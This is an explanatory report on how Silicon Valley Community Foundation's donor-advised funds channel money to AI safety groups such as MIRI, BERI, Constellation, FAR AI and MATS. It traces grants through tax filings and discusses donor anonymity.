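# Silicon Valley Community Foundation as a conduit for AI safety philanthropy

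## What the foundation is and how a donor-advised fund works

Silicon Valley Community Foundation (SVCF) is a public charity in Mountain View, California. It makes grants in the two counties around it and holds charitable accounts for technology donors, who advise it on grants to organizations almost anywhere. Those accounts are why a regional charity matters to AI safety, the research and policy work meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Some of the field's largest private funders have used them, including Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and other donors on their grants. SVCF's 2024 tax return, as published by the nonprofit data site Siviq, lists $10.0 million to Constellation Research Center, a Berkeley workplace for AI safety researchers, $6.0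 million to the research group FAR AI, and $4.0 million to MATS Research, which trains newcomers to the field. The total is large for AI safety but only about 0.6 percent of the $3.3 billion that SVCF granted that year.

The statement that SVCF gave Constellation $10 million identifies the legal entity that paid. Because of how SVCF's accounts work, it does not show whose fortune the money came from or who chose Constellation.

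### The merger

A community foundation pools gifts from many donors, usually to serve one region. SVCF formed from the merger of two community foundations. Community Foundation Silicon Valley dated from 1954 and covered Santa Clara County, and Peninsula Community Foundation dated from 1964 and covered San Mateo County, to the north. The blog post *Emmett by Bay* (2006) reproduces an August 2006 press release that put their assets at $919 million and $612 million, respectively. The merged foundation opened in January 2007 under Emmett Carson, who had run the Minneapolis Foundation for the previous dozen years.

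SVCF was formed by the merger of two successful foundations. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Merger of Two Successful Funds Creates Philanthropy Powerhouse* (2007), their trustees had worked together for years and saw an opportunity to merge when one chief executive left and the other announced plans to step down. Paul Brest, then president of the Hewlett Foundation, told the newspaper that the old boundary between the two had confused donors and grantees. Hewlett and four other funders contributed $4.8 million towards the cost of the merger. By late 2007, SVCF had nearly $1.7 billion in assets and ranked fourth among American community foundations.

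SVCF's parent foundations had raised and spent money differently. The Silicon Valley parent took in more than $190 million in 2006, much of it from technology entrepreneurs and companies. Many of those entrepreneurs had opened donor-advised funds, accounts from which the donor recommends the grants. The foundation gave away only $1.1 million that year at its own discretion. Peninsula raised less, $116 million, but had the larger endowment and made about $7 million in discretionary grants. SVCF came to resemble the Silicon Valley parent. *Silicon Valley Community Foundation* (2017), a ten-year review by the philanthropy research group Foundation Center, reports that donor-advised funds rose from 51 percent of SVCF's assets in 2007 to 83 percent in 2016.

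SVCF was also unusual in letting donors give far from home. In a five-year retrospective in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Carson wrote that some community foundations actively discourage donors who do not share their local interests. SVCF's merger documents instead committed it to supporting donors' own definitions of community, "locally, nationally, and around the globe." Foundation Center notes that discretionary grants from SVCF's endowment go only to Silicon Valley, and SVCF's own report *Taking Flight in Turbulent Times* (2009) describes a discretionary program of a little over $8 million a year for San Mateo and Santa Clara counties. Constellation and MATS are in Berkeley, outside both counties, so if the rule still held in 2024, their money almost certainly came from donors' accounts rather than from grants chosen by SVCF's staff.

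### From shares to a grant

Suppose a founder bought shares in her own company years ago for almost nothing, and the company has since gone public, making them worth $10 million. She gives them to SVCF, which opens an account under a name she chooses. SVCF, as the account's sponsor, now owns the shares, and she cannot spend them on herself. The gift is irrevocable, as SVCF's online page for the *Oak Foundation Giving Fund* tells donors.

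The founder takes her tax deduction for the year of the gift, even though no working charity has received any of the money yet. *Donor-Advised Funds*, a guide for supporters of the food bank Second Harvest of Silicon Valley, gives the example of a couple who put $100,000 into such an account, deduct it, and can then take as long as they need to choose charities. SVCF would normally sell the founder's shares and invest the proceeds. The balance then grows tax-free, as *How Does a Donor Advised Fund Work* explains for The San Diego Foundation's own accounts.

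The donor can recommend a grant this year or in ten years, but her recommendation does not bind SVCF. Its staff must first check that the recipient is eligible and that the donor gets nothing in return for the grant. The check is quick for American charities. Carson wrote that most community foundations "routinely approve" such recommendations, using online tools to confirm a charity's status. Foreign organizations take more work because the sponsor must establish that they would qualify under American rules. SVCF then pays the grant from its own funds and in its own name. The sponsor can legally refuse a recommendation, but ordinarily the donor, or whoever advises her, chooses the grant.

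### What the founder saves

Much of the appeal is the tax treatment, which changed in 2026 when two limits that Congress had passed the previous July took effect. Donors who itemize can now deduct only the part of their yearly giving above 0.5 percent of their income, and for those in the top bracket a deduction saves 35 cents on the dollar, down from 37.

If the founder had sold her shares, nearly all of the $10 million would have been taxable gain. The federal rate on long-term gains at her income level is 20 percent, plus a 3.8 percent tax on investment income, so she would have owed $2.38 million and kept $7.62 million before state tax. This assumes she has already used up an exemption for small-company stock, which can shelter $10 million or more of a founder's gain. California would have taken up to another $1.33 million. Because she donates the shares without selling them, she owes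 none of this, and neither does SVCF, which is tax-exempt.

The donor can also deduct the gift, up to a ceiling of 30 percent of her income for appreciated shares held for over a year. If she has $40 million of ordinary income that year, the ceiling is $12 million and her gift fits under it. The 0.5 percent floor removes $200,000, which leaves $9.8 million to deduct and saves her $3.43 million at a 35 percent rate. She could have kept $7.62 million by selling the shares instead, so putting $10 million into the account has cost her about $4.2 million, leaving state tax aside. With an income of $10 million, she could deduct no more than $3 million in the first year and would carry the rest forward for up to five more.

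Donating shares saves capital gains tax only if the donor would otherwise have sold them. A founder who meant to hold her shares until death would never have paid the tax, since her heirs would inherit them at their current value for tax purposes. She would also get the same tax result by giving the shares directly to a charity. The advantage of a donor-advised fund is that she can take the deduction now and choose grantees later. This helps because a founder may have one year of enormous income, when her company is sold or goes public, before she has decided where the money should go. The delay is especially useful in a field as young as AI safety, where some of the eventual grantees may not exist yet.

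SVCF can also take gifts that a small research group would struggle to handle. An SVCF brochure advertises the foundation's experience with entrepreneurs who give illiquid or restricted assets. In 2024, though, such assets were a small share of gifts by value. In the Siviq data for that year, 203 gifts of publicly traded securities were worth $2.03 billion, and four gifts of closely held stock were worth $2.6 million.

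### Two other legal forms

The founder could instead have set up a private foundation, a charity that one person or family usually funds and may also run, or a supporting organization, a separate charity whose tax status depends on its relationship with a public charity such as SVCF. The table compares both with a donor-advised fund under the federal rules for 2026.

| | Donor-advised fund | Private foundation | Supporting organization |
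|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Sponsor owns the money and decides; donor advises | Donor and family may control the board | Own board, tied to the supported charity; donor may not control it |
| Minimum payout | None | About 5 percent of investment assets a year | None for most; at least 3.5 percent of assets for some with looser ties |
| Deduction limit, as a share of income | 60 percent for cash, 30 percent for appreciated shares | 30 percent for cash, 20 percent for appreciated listed shares | Same as a donor-advised fund |
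| Deductible value of long-held unlisted shares | Appraised market value | Original cost | Appraised market value |
| Public record | Sponsor's Form 990 lists grants, without the account or donor behind each | Form 990-PF lists every grant and names large donors | Own Form 990 lists grants; donors' names stay private |

For a founder whose company has not yet gone public, the row on unlisted shares may decide the choice between a private foundation and SVCF. If she gives $10 million of these shares to SVCF, she can deduct their full appraised value, within the yearly limit, whereas a gift to a private foundation lets her deduct only what she paid for them, which is almost nothing.

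The donor gives up formal control of the money, and the public loses much of the record of her giving. SVCF's tax return lists the whole charity's grants together, whereas a private foundation's return connects each grant to a named donor.

Some donors use more than one form. The philanthropist Jeff Skoll has both a private foundation and a supporting organization of SVCF called the Skoll Fund. At the end of 2024, the foundation had assets of $811 million and the fund had $942 million, according to Skoll Foundation's *About Financials*. The foundation files Form 990-PF; the fund files an ordinary Form 990, and SVCF includes the fund's accounts in its own financial statements. The larger but less familiar k18n Foundation, also in Mountain View, has the stated purpose of supporting SVCF's programs. According to Grantable's *k18n Foundation*, a profile drawn from tax data, it held $2.3 billion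 in 2024 and made a single grant, of $40.9 million, to SVCF. A private foundation of that size would have had to pay out roughly $100 million.

People disagree about whether donor-advised funds should have a minimum payout requirement of their own. SVCF moves an account's money into its own community fund if the account makes no grants for two years, chief executive Nicole Taylor said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Where Tech, Politics and Giving Meet* (2024), an interview by the Associated Press.

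### Growth and the large technology gifts

SVCF grew slowly in its first five years. It managed $1.5 billion at the end of 2008, after the crash, and a little over $2 billion in 2012. Growth sped up when Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan gave 18 million Facebook shares, worth about $500 million, in December 2012. A year later they gave another 18 million, by then worth $990 million. Silicon Valley Community Foundation's *Return of Exempt Organization* for 2013 shows total assets rising from $2.2 billion to $3.9 billion in twelve months. In 2014, GoPro founder Nick Woodman and his wife Jill gave nearly $500 million in GoPro stock, and WhatsApp co-founder Jan Koum gave over $500 million.

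SVCF's assets reached $13.5 billion at the end of 2017, more than the Ford Foundation had, with a third of that in cryptocurrency valued near the top of its market. A year later they had fallen to $8.9 billion. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Silicon Valley Community Foundation Assets Plunge $4.6 Billion* (2019) reported that SVCF attributed the drop "entirely" to an accounting change, from valuing cryptocurrency at year-end prices to valuing it at its price on the day of the gift. That explanation is accurate but incomplete, because the cryptocurrency's market value fell from $4.5 billion to $815 million, so most of the drop would have appeared under the old method too.

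These totals include the supporting organizations. SVCF's own Form 990 excludes them, so its totals are lower, with assets of $12.6 billion for 2017 in the filings collected in ProPublica's *Silicon Valley Community Foundation*. By that measure, assets peaked at $14.5 billion in 2021. They had fallen to $10.4 billion by the end of 2023, a year in which SVCF spent $5.2 billion and took in $1.6 billion. They recovered to $12.3 billion in 2024, helped by a January gift of $1.1 billion in shares from Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings.

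None of these gifts were for AI safety. Foundation Center ties the Zuckerberg and Chan money to education and health, and those two subjects received about half of the grant dollars it could classify between 2007 and 2016. All science and engineering received 4 percent. The large gifts matter here because they made SVCF a place where technology fortunes routinely go, with staff used to receiving very large blocks of stock and paying out very large grants. By 2024 the Associated Press could infer from SVCF's reported grants that its clients included people whose wealth came from artificial intelligence. SVCF does not comment on specific donors.

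## What funders and grantees say about the money's route

Several AI safety funders have described their dealings with SVCF. They usually make clear who gave the money and who chose the grantee, but for most individual grants neither the funder nor the grantee names the legal entity that paid.

### Good Ventures and the Open Philanthropy Project Fund

Good Ventures said on its website in 2013 that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna founded it in 2011 as a supporting organization of SVCF. According to LittleSis, a database of ties between wealthy people and institutions, Good Ventures held $262 million in December 2016.

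The name "Good Ventures" soon covered more than one organization. In 2012 the couple created the Good Ventures Foundation, a private foundation, and Good Ventures LLC, an investment firm that donates its net earnings to the foundation. According to Good Ventures' *Our structure and leadership*, the website covered both, along with the Open Philanthropy Project Fund, a donor-advised fund at SVCF. The original supporting organization closed at the end of 2018. For several years, a grant from "Good Ventures" could have come from a charity attached to SVCF, a separate private foundation, or an account that SVCF owned.

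The account took its name from Open Philanthropy, the adviser that recommends most of Moskovitz and Tuna's grants. Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and began operating independently in 2017. On its *Who We Are* page, from about 2020, Open Philanthropy said it "typically" recommended grants to the Open Philanthropy Project Fund. Moskovitz and Tuna supplied most of the money, though other donors had contributed in the past. Open Philanthropy sometimes paid a grant from its own charity instead, or sent its recommendation to Good Ventures, to a sister organization that could fund political work, or to organizations that the couple neither controlled nor mainly funded.

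For a typical grant of that period, Moskovitz and Tuna gave the money, Open Philanthropy's staff chose the grantee, and SVCF paid the grant. The couple also had some influence over the choice, because they held two of the five board seats at Open Philanthropy LLC, which employed the staff who recommended grants. Open Philanthropy had decided in 2017 to organize as a company rather than a private foundation so that those staff could also work on opportunities outside tax-exempt charities.

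Nobody has published a figure for what share of grants "typically" represents. InfluenceWatch, a site run by the conservative Capital Research Center, counted 998 grants worth $1.17 billion from Open Philanthropy and its affiliated funds by September 2020. It reported that most had gone through the account at SVCF, citing Open Philanthropy's general grants database. InfluenceWatch also wrongly describes the account, which was part of SVCF, as an LLC. Its estimate may be right, but it adds little evidence beyond Open Philanthropy's own statement.

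Some of the money passed through two bodies linked to SVCF. In 2016 the supporting organization granted $64.3 million to American organizations, according to tax data on Siviq. One recipient was SVCF itself, for the Open Philanthropy Project Fund's grantmaking, so anyone who adds Good Ventures' grants to SVCF's will count those dollars twice. The same return shows that the fund existed by 2016, though LittleSis dates it to 2017. In 2018, its final year, the supporting organization paid $99.3 million to only four grantees, according to the charity database Impala. With so few recipients, it was probably distributing its remaining assets.

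### The move away from SVCF

A later, undated page, Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, still describes the organization as "typically" recommending grants to a donor-advised fund at SVCF. Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy has been called since 2025, lists the bodies that award the grants it recommends in *Our Structure*, in this order: Coefficient Giving Advisors, donor-advised funds, the Coefficient Giving Action Fund, and the Good Ventures Foundation. This newer description does not name SVCF or use the word "typically". Coefficient Giving Advisors is a public charity, so it can accept deductible gifts and pay grants in its own name, much as SVCF did for the Open Philanthropy Project Fund.

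The list leaves open whether the couple's money still passes through SVCF. Its order may not reflect the amounts, and "donor-advised funds" may include the old account. Good Ventures has also cut detail from its own description. Its *Governance* now names only the private foundation and unspecified "other entities".

The wording on these pages changed sometime between about 2020 and the aftermath of the 2025 renaming, but the payments may have shifted earlier. OECD's *Development Co‑operation Profiles* reports that the private Good Ventures Foundation provided $203.4 million for international development in 2024, a large sum for a foundation that Open Philanthropy's older pages described as an occasional payer. Most of that money went to malaria control and other health work, though, and the SVCF account could have kept paying for AI safety while the foundation paid for health. SVCF's large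 2024 grants to Constellation, FAR AI and MATS would fit that division, but its tax return does not connect them to Moskovitz and Tuna, so any change in how the AI grants were paid cannot be firmly dated.

The renaming also made the adviser's name a less reliable guide to who the donors were. Coefficient Giving (2025) announced that it had directed more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and more than twice as much by late 2025. It was also turning its programs into multi-donor funds. Readers could safely assume in 2017 that Moskovitz and Tuna funded an Open Philanthropy grant, but the same assumption could be wrong for a Coefficient Giving grant in 2026.

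### Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls itself a "virtual fund". It collects applications and organizes their evaluation to help donors decide where to give. A changing group of independent assessors makes the recommendations. They use the donors' priorities as a guide but can recommend applications outside those priorities.

SFF began in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports university groups working on threats to humanity's survival. BERI's money had come from Tallinn. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who co-founded BERI, established SFF with Tallinn's support. SFF keeps a donor-advised fund at SVCF under its own name. It "occasionally" uses donor-advised funds elsewhere, and some grants go through Survival and Flourishing Corp, which builds its evaluation software.

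Some of Tallinn's early money could therefore have gone from him to BERI, then to SFF's account at SVCF, and then to a grantee. SVCF's tax return would record only the last payment.

SFF publishes its recommendations in a table that lists the donor under "Source" and the legal body that accepts the money under "Receiving Charity". The receiving charity is often different from the project that will spend the money. In 2026, for example, SFF recommended $351,000 for AI Impacts, a group that studies the likely course of AI development, with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as the receiving charity. Someone who searched a payer's tax return for "AI Impacts" would probably miss the grant, because the payment would be to MIRI. BERI is the receiving charity for seven entries in the same round.

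The receiving charity can also change after the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) announces a grant. SFF first listed the Beacon Institute for Global Catastrophic Risk as the receiving charity for a 2026 grant to a network of researchers who study the theory of AI agents. A table it published slightly later lists Principles of Intelligence instead.

SFF's grant table has no column for who sends the payment. When SFF lists Tallinn as the source, it identifies whose money is involved, but he could have sent it from his own bank account, an account at SVCF, or one at another sponsor. SFF has said only that it keeps an account at SVCF, which does not establish that all of Tallinn's grants go through it.

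Some of the 2026 recipients are businesses, which makes it more plausible that the donor paid them directly rather than through a donor-advised fund. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, is a public benefit corporation, and Pronomos Capital Management is an investment firm. A donor-advised fund can support a business's charitable work only if the sponsor becomes legally responsible for monitoring and reporting on the spending. A donor who pays the business directly avoids that requirement but gives up the tax deduction.

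SFF expects its 2026 main round to distribute $63.64 million, more than twice the top of its $14 million to $28 million estimate. Much of the increase came from Moskovitz, whom SFF lists with Tallinn on 70 entries. In 2025, SFF credited Tallinn alone for its grants to FAR AI and to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong. In 2026, Moskovitz's share of the Lightcone grant was $3.0 million, his largest in the round.

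The amounts in the table add up to about $63.1 million, close to the announced total. Tallinn's share is $34.1 million, including $9.0 million that SFF marks separately, and Moskovitz's is $29.0 million. SFF does not say which body pays either share. It names Moskovitz personally, not Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, so his share could come from the private foundation, a donor-advised fund at SVCF or elsewhere, or his personal money. SFF's assessors evaluated the applications, so Moskovitz drew on different advisers from the staff who recommend most of his grants.

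### What reached MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, one of the oldest organizations working on risks from advanced AI, publishes the names of its donors. Its *Top Contributors* page, updated on April 30, 2026, lists Open Philanthropy as the largest, with $15,925,143. The page also lists SFF ($3,372,000), Tallinn ($1,631,447) and BERI ($1,101,000). SVCF does not appear, although its tax returns record payments to MIRI. MIRI evidently credits the donor or the adviser rather than the legal payer. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page describes Open Philanthropy as a joint initiative with Good Ventures, again without mentioning SVCF.

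Open Philanthropy has explained in detail how it chose MIRI. In 2016 it recommended $500,000 despite strong reservations about MIRI's research. In October 2017 it recommended $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. The main reason was an outside machine learning researcher's very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Open Philanthropy's advisers were still skeptical on balance, but Open Philanthropy now thought MIRI's work had a real chance of proving extremely valuable.

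A committee set the size of the next grant by combining its members' judgments. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, the grant came to $2.65 million over two years, including an addition that November. Another $7.7 million followed in 2020.

In each case Open Philanthropy wrote that it "recommended" the grant. That wording fits a grant from a donor-advised fund, but Open Philanthropy also made recommendations to the Good Ventures Foundation. Good Ventures describes the 2017 grant in nearly the same words on its website. Because the website covered both the private foundation and the SVCF account, the listing is consistent with payment by either.

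These statements suggest that some of MIRI's grant money is more likely than the rest to have passed through SVCF, but none of them shows that a particular grant did.

| Money credited to | Amount | Through SVCF? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, general support from 2017, 2019 and 2020 | $14.1 million | Likely | Open Philanthropy "typically" used its SVCF account in this period |
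| Open Philanthropy, remainder of MIRI's total | $1.8 million | Unknown | The supporting organization was still paying grants in 2016, and MIRI does not itemize the rest |
| SFF | $3.4 million | Likely for part | SFF has an account at SVCF, but MIRI may also credit it with grants that Tallinn paid by another route |
| Tallinn | $1.6 million | Unknown | MIRI names no paying body |
| BERI | $1.1 million | Unknown | BERI is a charity and could have paid MIRI directly |

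Open Philanthropy lists five grants to MIRI, including $150,000 for retraining people to work on AI safety. They total $14.8 million, about $1.2 million less than MIRI's figure. The gap may exist because MIRI counts matching funds toward the total of the donor whose gift attracted them. Part of it may also come from grants for projects that MIRI hosts, such as AI Impacts.

### The Future of Life Institute

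The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which Tallinn co-founded, works to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other technologies. In 2015 it held the first formal competition for AI safety research grants, after Elon Musk announced a $10 million donation. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes the selection process. FLI planned to spend about $6 million in the first round and received nearly 300 applications. Open Philanthropy, then still part of GiveWell, reviewed the early proposals with help from Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic. It concluded that good projects would go unfunded and added $1,186,000. A review panel chose the 37 projects that received grants.

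GiveWell's account of the round does not mention SVCF. Future of Life Institute's *Finances*, which briefly describes the program, credits only Musk with the seed funding. Neither source rules out SVCF as a payer, because GiveWell explains how the panel divided the money but not how it reached the research teams. It is also unclear which body paid Open Philanthropy's share. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute* lists SVCF among FLI's past funders. If so, SVCF sent money to FLI at some point, probably on the advice of one of SVCF's account holders.

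The evidence is better for money moving the other way. Intellispect's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile drawn from tax data, records a $10 million grant from FLI to SVCF for "charitable work in support of FLI's mission". The grant almost certainly dates from 2021, when Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave FLI cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million. It was one of three grants in a year when FLI had $537 million in assets. According to Grantable's *Future of Life Institute*, FLI made three grants in 2021, and its assets were down to $11.8 million by the end of 2022. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute* puts the grant in 2024, but Future of Life Institute's *2024 FLI Audited Financials* gives total grants of only $7.3 million for that year and $9.2 million for 2023.

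FLI probably put the $10 million into an account at SVCF and kept the right to advise on it, since a regional community foundation would be an odd choice for an outright gift in support of FLI's mission. However, the stated purpose does not mention an account.

FLI was more specific in 2024, when it gave SVCF $2,470,096 for named projects, including the AI policy group Encode, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, the Collective Intelligence Project, and university research on the consequences of nuclear war. FLI chose the projects, and SVCF was to pass the money on. Impala's *Future of Life Institute* puts FLI's total recorded grants to SVCF at $14.7 million, which leaves about $2.2 million beyond the two payments described here.

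## What the tax filings show and what they hide

SVCF lists its American grants on Schedule I, a public part of its yearly Form 990. Each line gives the recipient's name, address and tax status, the amount, and a purpose, which SVCF usually gives in a word or two, such as "Education" or "Sciences". The form has no column for the account that supplied the money or the person who recommended the grant. Grantable counts 3,576 grants on the 2024 list.

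Other parts of the return give only totals for donor-advised funds, covering the number of accounts, their value, and the money going in and out. Foreign recipients are even harder to identify because the public form gives a region, an amount and a purpose but no name. According to Siviq, SVCF's 2024 return shows $160 million in foreign grants. That total would include any grant SVCF made directly to an AI safety group in London or Prague.

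A recipient's tax return does little to identify the donor behind a grant made through SVCF. Charities report their large donors to the IRS on Schedule B, but federal law lets public charities remove the names and addresses from the copy they release. Even a complete Schedule B from BERI would list SVCF as the contributor, since SVCF owned the money when it made the grant. SVCF's Schedule B would list donors to SVCF without connecting their gifts to later grants.

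Private foundations have less privacy than donor-advised funds. Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* for the year to June 2023 names Tuna as president and Moskovitz as secretary and treasurer, and reports $320.9 million in grants paid. The foundation received $1.9 billion in contributions that year. It answered "No" when asked whether it had given to any donor-advised fund that it or its insiders advised. The foundation was therefore not adding money to the couple's account at SVCF, although they could have done so themselves.

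### Matching the payments to BERI

BERI is a good test case because it received money through several sponsors and from funders that publish their grants. Grantable's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, compiled from tax returns, records $19.6 million from nine funders between 2020 and 2024. SVCF paid $12.9 million of it, about two-thirds, and described every payment as "Public Safety". National Philanthropic Trust, another large sponsor of donor-advised funds, described its own grants to BERI as "Human Services" in two years and "Education" in another.

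SVCF appears once a year in these records, but Open Philanthropy alone announced at least five grants to BERI in 2022. Each SVCF entry can therefore combine several grants from more than one account.

The amounts suggest that Tallinn's grants to BERI did not go through SVCF, even though the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) keeps an account there. The table compares the grants from Tallinn to BERI that SFF lists with the payments that Grantable records. Founders Pledge is a charity that also sponsors donor-advised funds.

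| Year | Tallinn's grants on SFF's list | Paid by Founders Pledge | Paid by SVCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $750,200 |
| 2021 | $1,596,000 | $1,596,000 | $703,000 |
| 2022 | $328,000 | $318,000 | $5,165,300 |
| 2023 | $1,708,000 | $881,000 | $4,807,310 |
| 2024 | $411,000 | $371,000 | $1,514,060 |

The 2021 figure includes $247,000 that SFF recommended in late 2020 and Founders Pledge evidently paid the next year. The $10,000 difference in 2022 is a single grant for the Oxford China Policy Lab. Founders Pledge's descriptions of its payments for 2020 and 2022 name the same projects as SFF's list. Tallinn's grants to BERI in these three years almost certainly did not go through SVCF.

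The remaining SVCF figure, $703,000 in 2021, equals the sum of three amounts reported elsewhere. SFF's list credits $298,000 for BERI that year to Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur. Open Philanthropy recommended $210,000 in March for summer fellowships run with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, and $195,000 in November for the training program now called MATS, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*.

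The match is unlikely to be a coincidence, because the sum includes all of McCaleb's grants and both of Open Philanthropy's known ones, not just those that fit. No filing confirms it, though. The MATS announcement also mentions support from May 2021, and if that was a further payment to BERI, the totals no longer match. If the match is correct, a single line in SVCF's return combines grants from two unrelated donors, chosen by two sets of advisers.

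The method fails for 2022. SFF's rounds that year account for at most $10,000 of SVCF's $5.2 million, once the Founders Pledge payments are taken out. Open Philanthropy's five known grants come to about $3.6 million:

- $2,047,268 in November for the third group of MATS trainees, as Good Ventures reports
- $1,008,127 in April for the second group, as Open Philanthropy reports
- $400,000 for summer fellowships, according to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*
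- $100,000 for general support, listed by Good Ventures
- $40,000 over three years for a language model dataset at New York University, listed by Longterm Wiki

About $1.6 million remains. Some of it probably came from other Open Philanthropy grants, since Open Philanthropy mentions support in April 2022 for work on AI standards. Timing also makes the comparison less reliable, because SVCF may have paid the November grant in 2023, and Open Philanthropy revised the April figure in January 2023 and the dataset figure in 2024.

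BERI acts as a fiscal sponsor, receiving money for projects that have no charitable status of their own. SVCF's payments to BERI fell by $3.3 million between 2023 and 2024. Part of this apparent drop in support is probably money for MATS that no longer went through BERI, because by 2024 MATS was a separate charity that SVCF paid directly.

Other donors also make the grants harder to trace. In late 2023 SFF credited the Future of Life Institute with $252,000 for the Oxford China Policy Lab, again with BERI as the receiving charity. Grantable lists no such payment from the institute. SVCF could have made it, since the institute has passed on grants through SVCF, but so could another sponsor. By 2024 Open Philanthropy's recommended grants also had a second route, with Good Ventures Foundation paying BERI $307,000 directly, mostly for MATS.

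### MIRI and other recipients

The clearest match is for MIRI. SVCF's 2017 return, as published by Siviq, lists $3,750,000 to MIRI for "Sciences", the same amount Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy announced that year as a three-year grant. This makes it nearly certain that the grant passed through SVCF.

The full amount appears in one year even though the grant covered three. SVCF may have paid it all at once, or recorded the whole commitment when it approved the grant. The second is quite possible, since SVCF owed $706 million in approved but unpaid grants at the end of 2017. Comparing SVCF's tax return with a grantee's accounts year by year could therefore mislead.

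The next table adds five groups from the 2024 return, including two not yet mentioned. The Center for Applied Rationality runs workshops on reasoning and has received grants for Lightcone, and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative trains students in AI safety.

| Recipient | Year | Paid by SVCF | SVCF's description | Published grants to compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERI | 2020–2024 | $12,939,870 | Public Safety | Open Philanthropy: at least $3.6 million in 2022 |
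| MIRI | 2017 | $3,750,000 | Sciences | Open Philanthropy: $3,750,000 |
| Constellation | 2024 | $10,000,000 | Sciences | SFF: none |
| FAR AI | 2024 | $6,015,000 | Sciences | SFF: $963,000 in 2024 |
| MATS Research | 2024 | $4,042,029 | Sciences | SFF: $639,000 in 2024 |
| Center for Applied Rationality | 2024 | $2,290,000 | Health | SFF: $2,120,000 in 2024 |
| Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative | 2024 | $1,849,420 | Sciences | SFF: none in 2024 |

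Even if every SFF grant in the table went through SVCF, other donors or advisers must account for most of the money to FAR AI and MATS. Open Philanthropy is an obvious candidate, but its name does not appear in the return.

The figures for the Center for Applied Rationality are close but probably don't describe the same grants. All $2.12 million on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) list came from SFF's Initiative Committee, whose grants SFF processes through Survival and Flourishing Corp. SFF's older grants are better evidence. SFF listed "SFF DAF", apparently its account at SVCF, as the source of 32 grants in 2019 and 2020 worth about $2.9 million. About $1.0 million of that went to the Center for Applied Rationality, including money for LessWrong, while $90,000 went to MIRI and none to BERI. SFF has not used the "SFF DAF" label since.

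Adding up SVCF's payments would not give a reliable total for AI safety. In 2024, SVCF paid $5.1 million to Rethink Priorities, which studies animal welfare and global health as well as AI, and has received grants on behalf of AI groups such as Apollo Research. It also paid $7.8 million to two bodies at the University of California, Berkeley, which has an AI safety center among many other programs. AI safety grants could account for all, part or none of either amount.

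Money also moves between sponsors. SVCF's largest grant in 2024 was $1.59 billion to National Philanthropic Trust, nearly half of SVCF's grants that year. Grantable also records $925.6 million from the trust to SVCF between 2022 and 2024. If a donor moved an account from SVCF to the trust and then supported BERI, the public record would include both payments but nothing to connect them.

### The grant to Further Future Foundation

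Kindora's *About Silicon Valley Community Foundation* reports a grant of $1.309 billion from SVCF to Further Future Foundation in Berkeley, for "sciences". This is about 65 times what SVCF paid Constellation, FAR AI and MATS together in 2024. SVCF also described its grants to those three as "Sciences", and Constellation and MATS are in Berkeley too, but these similarities don't establish that Further Future Foundation is a new AI safety fund.

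The evidence does not support that. SVCF used the same description in 2024 for the Santa Cruz Museum of Natural History and a youth robotics competition. Kindora gives no donor or year for the grant. The grant cannot date from 2017 or 2024, because SVCF's largest grants in those years went to other organizations. SVCF's *Related Organizations and Unrelated Partnerships* (2022), which covers 2021, does not list Further Future Foundation among the charities under SVCF's control.

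Kindora mentions the $1.309 billion grant to Further Future Foundation beside payments of $586 million and $576 million to biomedical institutes backed by Zuckerberg and Chan. Kindora may have grouped the largest grants, so the placement is not evidence that the couple funded this one. The foundation's tax returns could show what it does with the money, but they might list SVCF as the source rather than the original donor. Until a document shows what the foundation does, the grant does not belong in any count of AI safety funding.

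### The argument over anonymity

The case for disclosure starts with the public's share of the cost. In the earlier example, tax relief covered much of the founder's gift, so other taxpayers in effect paid that part. That gives them some claim to know where the money went and on whose advice.

SVCF paid $2.0 million in 2024 to RAND, a research institute that advises governments on AI among many other subjects, and described the purpose as "Community Development". The grant may have had nothing to do with AI, but a legislator reading RAND's work on AI could not find out from the tax return. According to Kindora, Founders Pledge also gave RAND $1,000,000 in 2025, for the equally vague purpose "fund charitable activities". SFF's list probably explains that grant, because it shows Tallinn giving the same amount to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center.

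Funders can also have a financial interest in the companies that their grantees study. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. A group that tests AI models or proposes rules for AI companies may depend on someone who profits when one of those companies does well. Such a grant can still be worthwhile and the research sound, but readers can allow for the conflict only if they know about it.

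Donors have good reasons for privacy too. Some fear harassment for supporting an unpopular cause, and many do not want a stream of appeals from strangers. An engineer at an AI company might want to support a group that campaigns against her employer, and she could lose her job if her name were published. American courts have long treated donor privacy as a matter of freedom of association. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, a civil rights organization, to hand over its membership list.

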